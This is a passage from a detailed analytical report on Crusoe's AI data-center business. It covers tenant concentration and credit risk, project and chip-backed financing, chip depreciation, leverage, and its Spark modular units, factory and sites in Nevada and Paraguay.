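A customer can also put pressure on Crusoe without breaking a contract. If the reports about Meta are right, Meta accounts for about a third of the capacity at the five campuses, Oracle for a quarter, and Google and Microsoft for about a fifth each. Because each of them can offer Crusoe future projects worth billions of dollars or give them to someone else, Crusoe might agree to change a lease it could have enforced in court. A developer with a hundred small tenants could lose one without much harm, but it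 would struggle to fill a 1 GW campus with tenants that size.

### Can customers pay?

The best argument that Crusoe's contracts are safe is that its main tenants are among the richest companies in the world. Microsoft, Google and Meta earn large profits from businesses that existed before the AI boom. At a yearly rent of $1.6 million per megawatt, Microsoft would pay roughly $1.1 billion a year for its 672 megawatts of computing in Abilene. It plans about $170 billion of capital spending in 2026, so it could pay that rent even if its AI business did badly.

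Tenants also have a strong reason to keep paying once they have moved in. The chips at a campus like Abilene cost far more than a year's rent, and a tenant that stopped paying would have to switch them off and move them when few other sites have enough power. OpenAI also depends on the campus for its main products. Dina reported, citing a statement from Crusoe, that OpenAI trained its Astra model there.

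But these companies have made very large promises to many suppliers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Crusoe's $140 billion equals less than 5% of it.

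The $3 trillion in commitments is good evidence of demand, since companies rarely sign them unless they expect to need the capacity. The commitments also burden those companies much as debt would. The building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. They can keep this up for years by borrowing or cutting other spending. If AI earned less than they expect, they would probably cancel future projects before they stopped paying rent on existing ones, so Crusoe would mostly lose planned projects.

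Oracle is in a weaker position because it has a lower credit rating than Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta, has borrowed heavily to build data centers, and depends on OpenAI for much of its future growth. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. That averages about $60 billion a year, several times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

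Oracle's lease at Abilene still gives Crusoe some protection. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would normally still owe the rent, and it could offer the computing capacity to another customer. Microsoft's quick decision to take over OpenAI's planned expansion suggests that Oracle would find one in the present market. But if OpenAI failed, the cause would probably be a fall in demand for AI or in investors' willingness to fund AI companies. Other customers would then be harder to find, and Oracle would have lost income at many data centers at once.

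Crusoe's smaller cloud customers are the most likely to miss payments. Many are young companies that pay their computing bills partly with money from investors, so they could run out of cash even while their products were growing. Each one matters little to Crusoe, but they are in the same industry and often raise money from the same investors, so several could run short of cash at once.

A weak market would also make losing a tenant more expensive for Crusoe, because it has borrowed so much. Suppose a building brings in $100 million a year in rent and its loan payments are $75 million a year. If the tenant leaves and the next one pays 25% less, the rent only covers the loan payments, and Crusoe earns nothing even though the building is full.

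## Who pays for the buildings and the chips?

Crusoe supplies only a small part of the money for what it builds. Tenants such as Oracle buy the chips that go into their leased buildings, and banks and investment funds pay for most of the buildings. The $3.9 billion is useful to Crusoe mainly as its own contribution to projects, because lenders rarely finance the whole cost.

### What a gigawatt costs

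Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The broker Bernstein gave a lower figure, $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from the server assembler Foxconn for a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. The Bernstein and Foxconn splits in the table are calculated from their prices per server rack.

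| Estimate | Total per gigawatt | Chips and other computing equipment | Buildings, power and cooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | $44 billion | $30 billion | $14 billion |
| Bernstein | $35 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| Foxconn, for Vera Rubin | Up to $47 billion | $32 billion | $15 billion |

The three nearly agree on the cost of everything except the chips. Nvidia has given a total of $50 billion to $60 billion, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a range of $35 billion to $60 billion. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) attributes only 5% of the capital cost to the building itself, and the electrical equipment costs far more.

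At the first Abilene campus, about 69% of the power reaches the computers. If the same is true of all 6 GW that Crusoe has under contract, the computers will draw about 4.1 GW. At Epoch AI's prices, that comes to:

4.1 GW × $30 billion = about $123 billion for chips and other computing equipment

4.1 GW × $14 billion = about $57 billion for buildings, power and cooling

The $3.9 billion September round would cover about 2% of the total cost, or 7% of the cost without chips. Alone, it would build about 280 megawatts of data centers without chips, or less than 90 megawatts with them.

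Crusoe doesn't have to find all of this money. The tenant usually buys the chips on a leased campus, and the first Abilene campus and Google's campus already have their own financing. That leaves very roughly $37 billion for the other buildings. If the owners had to put up a third, about their share at Abilene, they would need around $12 billion, three times what Crusoe raised.

Crusoe Cloud is different because Crusoe has to provide the chips as well. The Jane Street contract probably needs 140 to 270 megawatts, judging by prices in similar contracts. Chips and other computing equipment for that much capacity would cost about $4 billion to $8 billion, so the equipment for this one customer could cost more than the whole round raised.

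### How project finance works

Developers of large buildings, power plants and toll roads have long used project finance, in which lenders rely on the income of a single project instead of the developer's whole business. For a data center, it usually works like this:

1. The developer sets up a project company that has no other business. It owns the buildings, and either owns the land or rents it. At Abilene, Crusoe's lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) negotiated a ground lease for the first phase.
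2. A tenant signs a long lease, often before construction starts.
3. Investors agree to put in part of the cost as equity, and banks lend the rest. The banks pay out a construction loan in stages, as the builder completes the work.
4. The tenant moves in and starts paying rent. The project company pays its running costs, then the interest and repayments on its loans. The owners get what is left.
5. The construction loan usually falls due within a few years. The project company repays it with a longer loan, by selling bonds, or by selling the buildings.

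This lets a young company borrow on the strength of its tenant. A bank might hesitate to lend Crusoe billions of dollars on its own credit, since it had revenue of only about $250 million in 2024. It can be much more comfortable lending against 15 years of rent from Oracle. In a May 2025 interview, Lochmiller gave long contracts with creditworthy tenants as the thing that unlocks capital on this scale, according to TBPN Digest's *Crusoe Energy secures $15B financing for 1.2 GW Abilene data center campus* (2025). (The summary gets his surname wrong, so its details need some caution.)

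If the project company stops paying its lenders, they can normally take over the buildings, the lease and the company itself. They would probably try to keep the tenant, since a data center with a paying tenant is worth far more than an empty one. They could then collect the rent or sell the property.

If a developer defaults on a "non-recourse" loan, the lenders can seize the project that secures it, but they can't demand money from the developer or seize its other projects. Crusoe could therefore lose everything it had invested in one campus without losing the rest of the company.

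There are usually exceptions. Lenders often require the parent company to guarantee that it will finish the building and pay for cost overruns. They can also hold it liable for fraud or for taking money out of the project improperly. A completion guarantee ends when the building is ready, so the parent's risk is greatest during construction. Most of Crusoe's contracted capacity is still under construction or not yet started. Whether Crusoe has given such guarantees is not public.

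A parent company may also rescue a project when it has no legal duty to do so. Crusoe needs the same few banks and tenants for its next campus, and abandoning one project would make the others harder to finance.

### The $15 billion at Abilene

Financing for Oracle's campus came in two phases. In October 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and with Primary Digital Infrastructure, a smaller firm specializing in data centers. The venture paid for the first two buildings. JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for them, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025).

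In May 2025, Crusoe (2025) and the same partners announced the second phase, with six more buildings, of what they now called a $15 billion joint venture. JPMorgan led a second loan. Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* quotes a *Financial Times* report that the bank had provided most of the debt through two loans totaling $9.6 billion, and that Crusoe and Blue Owl had invested about $5 billion in cash.

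These figures overlap, so adding them all together would give far too much.

| Figure | What it pays for or includes | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $15 billion | All eight buildings, debt and equity together | The total |
| $3.4 billion | The first two buildings, debt and equity together | Part of the $15 billion |
| $9.6 billion | Both JPMorgan loans | Part of the $15 billion |
| $2.3 billion | The loan for the first phase | Part of the $9.6 billion |
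| $7.1 billion | The loan for the second phase | Part of the $9.6 billion |
| About $5 billion | Cash from the owners | Part of the $15 billion |

Sacra lists the $7.1 billion loan as separate from the $9.6 billion. That would bring the debt to $16.7 billion, more than the whole project costs. The *Financial Times* included the $7.1 billion in its total, so Sacra seems to have counted it twice.

The two loans add up to $9.4 billion instead of $9.6 billion, and the debt and cash together come to $14.6 billion instead of $15 billion. Rounding could explain both gaps. Siegler quotes The Information as putting the cost at $1.4 billion a building, or $11.2 billion for eight. The other $3.8 billion may cover things like the power plant, fees and interest during construction, but nobody has published a breakdown.

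Debt pays for about 64% of the project. It covers 68% of the cost of the first phase, which has two buildings, and about 61% of the second, which has six.

The partners' announcements don't give Crusoe's share of the equity. Crusoe probably put in much less than half of the $5 billion, because it had raised only $950 million in its Series C and Series D combined, and Lochmiller told Latitude Media that the Series D money would go largely to Crusoe Cloud. Crusoe may own more of the six later buildings than of the first two. The first announcement named Blue Owl's funds and Primary as the sponsors and described Crusoe as the designer, builder and operator, while the second named Crusoe as a sponsor too.

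A developer can also receive a larger share of the profits than it paid of the initial cost, as a reward for finding the site and managing the work. If Crusoe has such an arrangement, its cash contribution understates its share of the campus's profits.

The first phase was a "forward takeout", which generally means that investors commit in advance to buy or fund a building that someone else is constructing. The developer can get its money back early and spend it on the next site. Primary's chief investment officer, Bill Stein, said this lets developers "recycle capital". In exchange, Crusoe gives up part of the rent for the next 15 years.

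According to TBPN Digest's summary, the rent covers the loans. A rough calculation supports this, although neither the rent nor the interest rate is public. If the campus earns $1.6 million a year per megawatt of computing power, the average implied by Crusoe's contract total, it would bring in about $1.3 billion a year. Repaying $9.6 billion in equal installments over 15 years at 6.75% interest would cost about $1.04 billion a year. That would leave the owners less than $300 million a year, a modest return on $5 billion. Most of their profit would come after the loans are repaid.

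None of the $15 billion pays for chips. The *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for the campus. That figure looks high, because Bernstein prices the computing equipment in a rack of 72 GPUs at $3.4 million, and at that rate 400,000 GPUs would cost about $19 billion. Adding $15 billion for the campus gives $34 billion, close to Epoch AI's total estimate of $31.2 billion. The $40 billion may include other equipment, or the newspaper's sources may have counted units that each contain two GPUs.

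### Loans secured on chips and contracts

Crusoe Cloud has no tenant to buy its chips, so Crusoe borrows against them. In March 2025, the investment firm Upper90 and several partners provided about $225 million that Crusoe could spend only on Nvidia GPUs and supporting equipment, according to insideHPC's *Upper90 Closes $225M Credit Facility to Crusoe to Expand AI Cloud Infrastructure* (2025). That September, Victory Park Capital provided $175 million for cloud capacity in Iceland, according to its law firm Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Victory Park Capital in Debt Financing* (2025).

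Lenders usually secure larger chip loans with a customer's contract as well as the chips. The cloud company can put the chips and the contract in a separate company, much as a developer does with a building. The customer's payments go first to the lenders. If the borrower defaults, the lenders can claim the chips and the income from the contract.

Crusoe seems to have wanted a loan of this kind for Jane Street's chips. Bloomberg reported earlier that Crusoe was "seeking" a loan backed by its contracts with Jane Street. Based on that report, The Next Web says Crusoe pledged the contract as collateral before the deal became public. Bloomberg's report does not show this, because a borrower can offer a contract to lenders months before it signs a loan. There is no public confirmation that Crusoe has signed this one.

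Pledging an unannounced contract would be proper, because lenders can read it in confidence. But Crusoe couldn't then freely spend the $13 billion, since much of the early income would go to the people who paid for the chips.

Rivals borrow in the same way. Nebius raised $775 million against chips it had already installed and the income from its contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs*). The loan is due in 2030, and its interest rate is 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing. Lambda borrowed about $1 billion for Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*).

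Borrowing costs depend heavily on who backs the payments. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares equipment loans made during 2026. CoreWeave paid about 7% on an $8.5 billion loan backed by its contract with Meta, and the lenders could pursue CoreWeave itself only in certain cases. CoreWeave had to guarantee another loan, of $2.6 billion, itself. That loan covered 70% of the cost of the GPUs, and CoreWeave had to fund the rest.

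On those terms, Crusoe would have to put in roughly $1.3 billion to $2.4 billion of its own money for Jane Street's chips, or between a third and three-fifths of the $3.9 billion September round. New equity supports the most spending when it goes toward chips. If Crusoe covered 30% of the cost, the whole round could support $13 billion of chips.

Jane Street is rich, but lenders may not treat its contract as they would Meta's. *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours*, Campbell's article for The Information, reported that a debt deal connected to the trading firm had gone badly with investors, though the deal doesn't appear to be one of Crusoe's.

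### Crusoe's other borrowing

In June 2025, an affiliate of the Canadian investor Brookfield gave Crusoe a $750 million credit line to speed up construction. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the amount Crusoe can borrow depends on the value of at least eight planned data centers for hyperscalers. Loans like this help early in a project, when a developer has to order equipment and prepare the site but can't yet get a full construction loan.

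The limit can also fall just as Crusoe loses expected income. If a customer drops a project, the lender will probably assign that project a lower value, and Crusoe may have to repay part of the loan. Norton Rose Fulbright does not name the eight projects, so the effect of later changes, such as Crusoe's departure from Wyoming, is unknown.

Crusoe's newest known loan is a $700 million facility for power infrastructure for its AI data centers, which it calls "AI factories". Crusoe and Neuberger Specialty Finance announced it on 22 October 2026, five weeks after the funding announcement. The interest rate, the length of the loan and the equipment it covers are not known. It could cover the gas engines and batteries that Crusoe has been ordering.

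Power equipment can be better security than chips. A gas turbine lasts for decades, and a lender could probably sell a used one because the waiting lists for new ones are long. But lenders still charge high rates when they doubt the project. Cape Fear Advisors found that Fermi, a Texas developer whose main project had only a non-binding letter of intent, paid 12.3% to 16.9% on its turbine and equipment loans. Crusoe has signed tenants and should be able to borrow more cheaply. Borrowing $700 million at 7% instead of 12.3% would save about $37 million a year in interest.

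The table lists Crusoe's known loans since 2023, apart from those for whole campuses.

| Date | Lender | Maximum amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2023 | Upper90 | $200 million | Nvidia chips |
| March 2025 | Upper90 and partners | $225 million | Nvidia chips and cloud equipment |
| June 2025 | Brookfield | $750 million | Data center construction |
| September 2025 | Victory Park Capital | $175 million | Cloud capacity in Iceland |
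| October 2026 | Neuberger | $700 million | Power equipment |

The maximum amounts add up to about $2 billion. What Crusoe actually owes may differ, because it may have repaid some loans and not fully used others. The list is also probably incomplete, since a private company can borrow without announcing it.

### How long do the chips stay useful?

A chip can become unprofitable long before it breaks. A newer model may do several times as much work with the same electricity, so customers will pay less for the old one. If the old chip's rent falls below the cost of power and staff, the owner saves money by switching it off.

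Companies disagree about how long servers last. In their 2025 accounts, CoreWeave spread the cost of its servers over six years and Nebius over four. Late that year, the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of using lifetimes that were too long for chips that Nvidia replaces with new models every two or three years. A longer lifetime raises reported profits because the company counts a smaller part of the cost each year.

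Some evidence supports the longer estimates. In November 2026, Crusoe's website still offered the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. But the H100's price had fallen a long way since the shortage of 2023, and a chip that works for six years can still earn most of its money in the first three.

Chips also break. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, cites a failure rate of about 9% a year, based on Meta's experience training its Llama 3 model. At that rate, more than a third of the chips would fail at least once in five years. The owner can repair or replace many of them, but needs a skilled team to keep the system running.

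McNulty argues that this makes chips awkward collateral. Lenders to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have the right to take over its 200,000-GPU Colossus data center and rent it out until they recover their money, but its value depends partly on staff who might leave. The law firm BCLP makes a related point in *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), but is more optimistic about sites, which, because power is scarce, can keep their value when the chips need replacing.

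The lenders reply that they don't expect to sell the chips, because they expect the customer's payments to repay the loan first. Cape Fear Advisors found that equipment loans with the borrower's backing ran for 4.5 to 4.75 years, slightly shorter than a five-year contract.

Suppose Crusoe buys $100 million of chips with a $70 million loan and repays the principal at a constant rate over 4.75 years. The next table compares what it still owes with two possible values for the chips.

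| After | Still owed | Value if chips lose 30% a year | Value if chips lose 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | $55 million | $70 million | $50 million |
| 2 years | $41 million | $49 million | $25 million |
| 3 years | $26 million | $34 million | $13 million |
| 4 years | $11 million | $24 million | $6 million |

If the chips lose 30% of their value a year, the lenders could always recover their money by selling them. If the chips lose 50% a year, a sale would not always cover the debt, and the lenders would depend on the customer's payments. But as long as the customer pays, the lenders get their money back at either rate, and the faster fall in value hurts only Crusoe, which owns the chips when the contract ends.

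The lenders' argument is fairly strong in the Jane Street case. A loan for 70% of the equipment would be about $3 billion to $6 billion, and the contract brings in $13 billion, which should be enough to repay the debt even after electricity and staff. Crusoe's own margin is less certain. If the contract needs 270 megawatts, the chips and the data center would cost almost $12 billion at Epoch AI's prices. That would leave little of the $13 billion for running costs and interest, unless the equipment can earn more after the five years.

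The argument is weaker if the customer fails. The most likely cause would be a slump in AI, which would also lower the price of used chips and the rent a new customer would pay. Jane Street has other income, so it is less exposed to a slump than an AI startup. The argument also depends on Crusoe getting the chips running on time.

Rents could also hold up better than pessimists expect. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* calculated in January 2026 that a year's rent for a server rack at on-demand prices exceeded the cost of building and running it for that year. Long contracts pay much less, and few racks are busy every hour, but an owner who could get those prices would recover the cost before the chips were old.

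### Late buildings and loans that fall due

When a building is late, interest still accrues on the money already borrowed. At 6.75%, the $7.1 billion loan for the second phase at Abilene costs about $40 million a month once the banks have paid it all out. Crusoe's schedule for those six buildings slipped by about half a year, but some opened earlier, so the delay probably cost much less than six months of interest on the whole loan. Chips waiting for a late building also lose value without earning anything.

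A finished data center can still run into financial trouble if its loan comes due long before its lease ends. PFI's *DC deals go short* describes five-year bonds that the developer Applied Digital sold for a data center in North Dakota, where an Oracle subsidiary has a 15-year lease. After five years, Applied Digital will have to repay or refinance the bonds, even if the tenant has always paid its rent on time.

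The cost of replacing a loan can change quickly. Investors accepted a yield of 6.75% on those bonds, but months earlier they had demanded about 10% on another of the company's bonds. An increase of that size on Abilene's $9.6 billion of debt would add more than $300 million a year in interest, about as much as the owners would have left over in the calculation above. The added interest would be somewhat lower in practice, because the owners would have repaid part of the debt before replacing the loan.

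The market for riskier bonds sometimes closes for a while. In October 2026, Second Order's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reported that Nebius had taken a 364-day loan from Citi while that market was closed ahead of the American midterm elections. A company that takes such a short loan is betting that better terms will be available within a year.

### How debt magnifies gains and losses

Suppose a data center costs $100 million, and its owners borrow $65 million and put in $35 million, which is close to the proportions at Abilene. The table shows what happens if the data center's value changes, leaving out rent and interest.

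| Value of the data center | Lenders get | Owners get | Owners' gain or loss | Gain or loss without debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $120 million | $65 million | $55 million | +57% | +20% |
| $100 million | $65 million | $35 million | 0% | 0% |
| $80 million | $65 million | $15 million | −57% | −20% |
| $60 million | $60 million | Nothing | −100% | −40% |

The loan stays the same size, so the owners take the whole gain, or the whole loss until their money runs out. In this example, debt makes their gain or loss almost three times as large.

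A second loan can increase the effect. If Crusoe owned the whole project and had borrowed $10 million of its $35 million through its own credit line, it would have only $25 million of its own money at stake. A 20% fall in the data center's value would then cost Crusoe 80% of that money. If the value fell to $60 million, the project's lenders would lose $5 million and could not recover it from Crusoe unless Crusoe had guaranteed the loan. But Crusoe would still owe the $10 million on its credit line and would have to repay it from its other businesses.

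## Why is Crusoe also making small data centers in a factory?

Crusoe makes its Spark units because it expects them to bring in revenue sooner than a new campus would, and because they can go where there is too little power for a campus. Four units began running in Nevada in June 2025. The company now talks of making as many as a thousand a year.

### What is in a Spark unit?

A Spark unit is a large box with racks for AI chips and the equipment to power, cool and remotely monitor them. It is 59 feet long, 13.5 feet wide and 13 feet high (Cavness, *Powering AI's future*, 2025). That is almost four times the volume of a standard 40-foot shipping container, though Forbes' *From Gigawatts To Grab-And-Go* (2026) describes the unit as a little larger than a shipping container. It is also wider than the 8.5 feet that American trucks can normally carry without a special permit.

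Crusoe's descriptions suggest that the factory fits out a unit while a crew prepares the site, which needs a foundation, a power supply and a fiber-optic link. A truck then delivers the unit, and the crew connects it. Once the chips are installed and working, Crusoe can add them to its cloud. The power can come from the grid, gas generators, or solar panels with batteries.

In March 2026 Crusoe was selling all of its Spark capacity through Crusoe Cloud. Forbes names one customer, Decart, which generates video with AI. Crusoe also wants to put units at hospitals and other places that need to keep their computing on site, and to offer "Edge Zones", which are groups of units in locations that cloud customers want. It had not opened any Edge Zones as of March 2026.

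The first version of Spark uses air cooling, which limits the chips it can hold. Nvidia's densest racks need liquid cooling, and Crusoe (2026) planned a liquid-cooled version for the second half of 2026. Racks are also drawing more power. McKinsey's *The AI infrastructure of the future* says current racks draw up to 140 kilowatts, the next generations will draw 600 kilowatts, and later ones will draw a megawatt. A one-megawatt unit could power about seven of today's racks but only one 600-kilowatt rack. *Integrated Design Principles*, from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes the same trend and warns that it makes older assumptions about power and cooling less reliable. Crusoe may therefore have to redesign Spark every few years, and older units may not be able to take new chips.

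At the launch, Crusoe (2025) cited "over 400 modular units already deployed" as proof of reliability. Most of those were probably the bitcoin-mining units it had agreed to sell to NYDIG. Crusoe learned to maintain equipment in remote places by running them, but AI customers need much higher uptime than bitcoin mining does.

### The Nevada site

The first Spark units are in Sparks, a city next to Reno, on a campus owned by the battery recycler Redwood Materials. Redwood built a small local power system, or microgrid, from a 20-acre solar array and used electric-car batteries. It can deliver 12 megawatts and store 63 megawatt-hours. The four original units held 2,000 GPUs, or about 500 each, according to Energy Connects' *Crusoe, Redwood Partner on Data Center Powered by Used Batteries* (2025).

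In March 2026 Crusoe (2026) and Redwood announced 20 more units, which would bring computing capacity to nearly seven times the original. They reported that the microgrid had been available 99.2% of the time over seven months. It was therefore unavailable for about 40 hours, but the site can also draw on the grid, and Crusoe reported 99.9% availability for its cloud service there. These results are encouraging, though they come from the two companies. Redwood's founder, JB Straubel, has since joined Crusoe's board, which Crusoe announced on the same day as the funding round.

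Expanding from four units to 24 changes how the site gets its power. ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator* puts the demand of all 24 units at 20 megawatts, so the first four probably drew about 3 megawatts. Full batteries could run those four for about 21 hours, long enough to last the night. For all 24 units, the batteries hold only about three hours of energy, and the microgrid cannot deliver 20 megawatts at once.

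Solar output is an even tighter limit. A 20-acre array can hardly average more than 2 or 3 megawatts over a year, so it would supply at most about 15% of the expanded site's electricity. Canary Media's *Crusoe taps not one but two novel battery technologies for AI buildout* reports that the new units will use the existing microgrid. Unless Redwood adds panels, most of the power will have to come from the grid, with the batteries helping when demand is high. The site would still show that Spark works, but it would no longer be a good example of AI running mainly on solar power.

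### Can small sites run the largest models?

Lochmiller argues that inference needs far fewer connected chips than training, that many places have small amounts of spare power, and that building in a factory avoids the shortage of construction workers. TechSpot quotes him as saying that using a campus like Abilene for inference "can be a bit of overkill".

The first premise is largely right. To run a model, a group of chips needs enough memory to hold it. A model with 2 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so 12 of them could hold the model, with little room left for users' requests. A model ten times as large would need about 110 chips. The leading companies don't publish the size of their models, but a Spark unit with 500 chips should have room for a model of any likely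 size.

Companies often run a model on more chips than it needs because spreading it out lets each chip serve more users. The Chinese company DeepSeek generated answers from its V3 model on groups of at least 320 GPUs. A group of that size would still fit in one unit, and Crusoe can link several units when a customer needs more.

AI agents that work for hours mostly don't need a larger site. An agent calls the model repeatedly while the chips keep a record of its work so far, and all of this can happen in one unit. The agent may also need files stored elsewhere, but the delay is small. If it fetched data 5,000 times from a data center 30 milliseconds away, it would wait two and a half minutes in total. A failure at the site is a bigger problem, because another site would have to reread the agent's whole record before continuing.

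Small sites are less efficient when demand is uneven. If requests for a model arrive at random, a group of chips that handles an average of 100 at a time needs about 20% spare capacity to cope with most busy moments, while a group that handles 10,000 needs about 2%. A unit serving one popular model probably handles thousands of requests at once, so it would waste little capacity, but a unit that keeps dozens of customers' own models ready, each on a few chips, would waste more. Crusoe can reduce the waste by sending extra requests to other sites.

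A large campus can also handle inference, because its owner can divide the chips into groups and run a copy of the model on each. Brannin McBee, CoreWeave's chief development officer, told Forbes that the company's data centers were split about evenly between training and inference, and that the split could reach 15% training and 85% inference within five years. If so, demand for inference will grow quickly, and large campuses can compete with small data centers for it.

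Cavness (2026) adds in *Going big (and small) in AI infrastructure* that small sites can be closer to users, so answers arrive faster. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through fiber and back. Someone waiting a second or more for a chatbot would not notice the delay. But live video at 30 frames a second allows only 33 milliseconds per frame, so distance matters a lot for a customer like Decart. It also matters for some robots.

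### How much spare power is there?

Crusoe has not published a list of sites or an estimate of how much power is available in small amounts. The premise is plausible, because a utility can often supply a few megawatts from an existing substation, whereas a campus may need new transmission lines. Small sites can also avoid some regulation. Texas's 2025 law on large power users, for example, applies to sites that use at least 75 megawatts, almost four times the demand of the expanded Nevada site.

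Redwood Materials similarly argues that connecting to the grid is getting slower and that more data centers will need their own power. Redwood sells batteries for such sites, so it benefits if people believe this, but Crusoe's use of on-site gas plants in Texas fits the claim.

Reaching a gigawatt with small data centers would be difficult because Crusoe would need 50 sites the size of the expanded Nevada one, each with its own land, local approvals and utility agreement. The best locations would be taken first. Crusoe found many such places for its bitcoin mines, but suitable places for AI are harder to find.

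### The plan for Paraguay

On 22 October 2026 Crusoe announced a project in Paraguay with Araico, a local energy and infrastructure developer. It will be Crusoe's first data center in Latin America, and the first computing capacity is due in mid-2027, according to ABC Color's *La 'fábrica de IA' Crusoe construirá en Paraguay un centro de datos* (2026). The power will come from Itaipú, the hydroelectric dam that Paraguay shares with Brazil.

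The first phase will be next to the dam's substation, and Crusoe plans to expand to 106 megawatts. Reports differ on what could follow: ServerNews' *Crusoe построит 106-МВт ЦОД в Парагвае совместно с Araico* (2026) gives 208 megawatts, while The Datatech Times' *Crusoe and Araico to build 106 MW AI compute hub in Paraguay* (2026) gives 280. The 280 figure is more likely, because The Rio Times' *Paraguay AI Hub Gets 286 MW Power Contract* (2026) reports that the state electricity company, ANDE, agreed to supply an AI campus with up to 286 megawatts for 15 years. ServerNews may have swapped two digits.

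Bogarín reported in *Araico y Crusoe usarán energía de Itaipú para un centro de IA* (2026) that the US State Department announced the partnership and that ANDE's president did not answer questions about the power contract. Paraguay's industry minister confirmed it later that day. Ríos (2026) gives a starting price of $48 per megawatt-hour, while the Rio Times gives $48.91. According to Ríos, the price will rise each year by 2.5% or by US inflation.

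At $48.91 per megawatt-hour, a constant load of 106 megawatts would cost about $45 million a year. On-site gas power in the United States, at $100 per megawatt-hour, would cost more than twice as much. But chips and other computing equipment for 106 megawatts cost about $3.2 billion at Epoch AI's prices, so the yearly saving is only about 1.5% of the equipment cost. Getting so much power by 2027 is probably worth more to Crusoe than the low price.

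Paraguay is a weak example of putting computing near users, because Crusoe evidently chose the site for its electricity. Telecompaper's *Crusoe to build first AI cloud facility in Paraguay with Araico* reports that the site will serve American cloud customers as well as the region. Miami is about 6,000 kilometers away, so a round trip takes at least 60 milliseconds, which is acceptable for chatbots and agents but too slow for live video.

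It is also unclear whether the project will use Spark. Spark units are about one megawatt each, so 106 megawatts would take more than 100 of them, a full year's output under the factory's first target. Araico is already building a $12 billion, 1.3-gigawatt campus there and could provide ordinary buildings instead. ServerNews lists Founders Fund, a Crusoe shareholder, among the campus's partners and investors.

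### The factory near Denver

Crusoe's 352,000-square-foot factory for Spark is in Brighton, Colorado. Crusoe announced it in March 2026 and expected to complete the first units there in the third quarter. Crusoe does not seem to have published production figures since, or confirmed that it met that date.

The $200 million investment reported by the press and the City of Brighton covers both the factory and a first fleet of Spark units, according to Crusoe's announcement. Epoch AI estimates that a campus costs about $14 million per megawatt without chips. At that price, the whole $200 million would pay for only 14 units, so either the first fleet is small or Crusoe expects to make units for much less.

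In March Crusoe hoped to make 100 units a year, or about 0.1 GW. In September Lochmiller said the factory could eventually make up to 1 GW a year, ten times as much. That would mean finishing about four units every working day. It may be possible, but Crusoe has not explained how or when it would reach that rate.

Paying for chips may limit Crusoe more than the factory's capacity does. Filling 1 GW of units a year would take roughly $20 billion to $30 billion of computing equipment, depending on how much of the power goes to cooling. The upper figure is about the same as Crusoe's valuation. Crusoe could borrow much of the money, as it does for its cloud now, or sell units to customers who bring their own chips. Until it does one of these on a large scale, the factory's potential output of 1 GW a year is a poor guide to future revenue.

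The factory should help with the labor shortage. Crusoe planned to hire about 200 people to make 100 units a year, which is two person-years of work per megawatt. The Abilene campus had nearly 5,000 workers at its peak. If it averaged half that over about two and a half years, construction took about five person-years per megawatt. This comparison is rough and understates the labor Spark needs, because it leaves out the work of preparing each site.

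Factory workers can also live in one place and repeat the same tasks, while builders have to move to wherever the next campus is. But Crusoe still needs electricians at every site, and its campuses get part of the same advantage because some of their equipment comes ready-made from its factories.

### Weeks or years?

Crusoe says that Spark cuts construction in the field from years to weeks, as Dina reported. Those weeks cover only the work at the site. Crusoe says it needs at least three months to deliver a unit, and the Nevada project took just under four. Its first two buildings at Abilene took about fifteen months, so even its campuses can open in well under two years.

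Land clearing for Microsoft's campus began in November 2025, according to Epoch AI (2026), which expects the first building to open in September 2027, slightly later than Crusoe's own date of mid-2027. The next table compares the speed of each project. The Spark figures may include power for cooling, which the campus figures exclude.

| Project | Time | Capacity | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
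| Abilene, first two buildings | 15 months | 200 MW | 13 MW |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | About 29 months | 824 MW | 28 MW |
| Microsoft's first building | About 22 months, planned | 336 MW | 15 MW |
| First four Spark units in Nevada | Just under 4 months | About 3 MW | Under 1 MW |
| Spark factory, March goal | 12 months | 100 MW | 8 MW |
| Spark factory, September goal | 12 months | 1,000 MW | 83 MW |

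A customer who needs a few megawatts can get them much sooner from Spark than from a campus. But a campus has so far been the faster way to add hundreds of megawatts, and it will remain so unless the factory grows far beyond its March goal.

The claimed timeline of weeks also leaves out most of what delays data centers. Crusoe still has to find land, get permits, and secure a grid connection or build its own power supply. It may also have to wait for chips. The Nevada project was close to a best case because Redwood supplied the batteries and already had an industrial campus with a grid connection.

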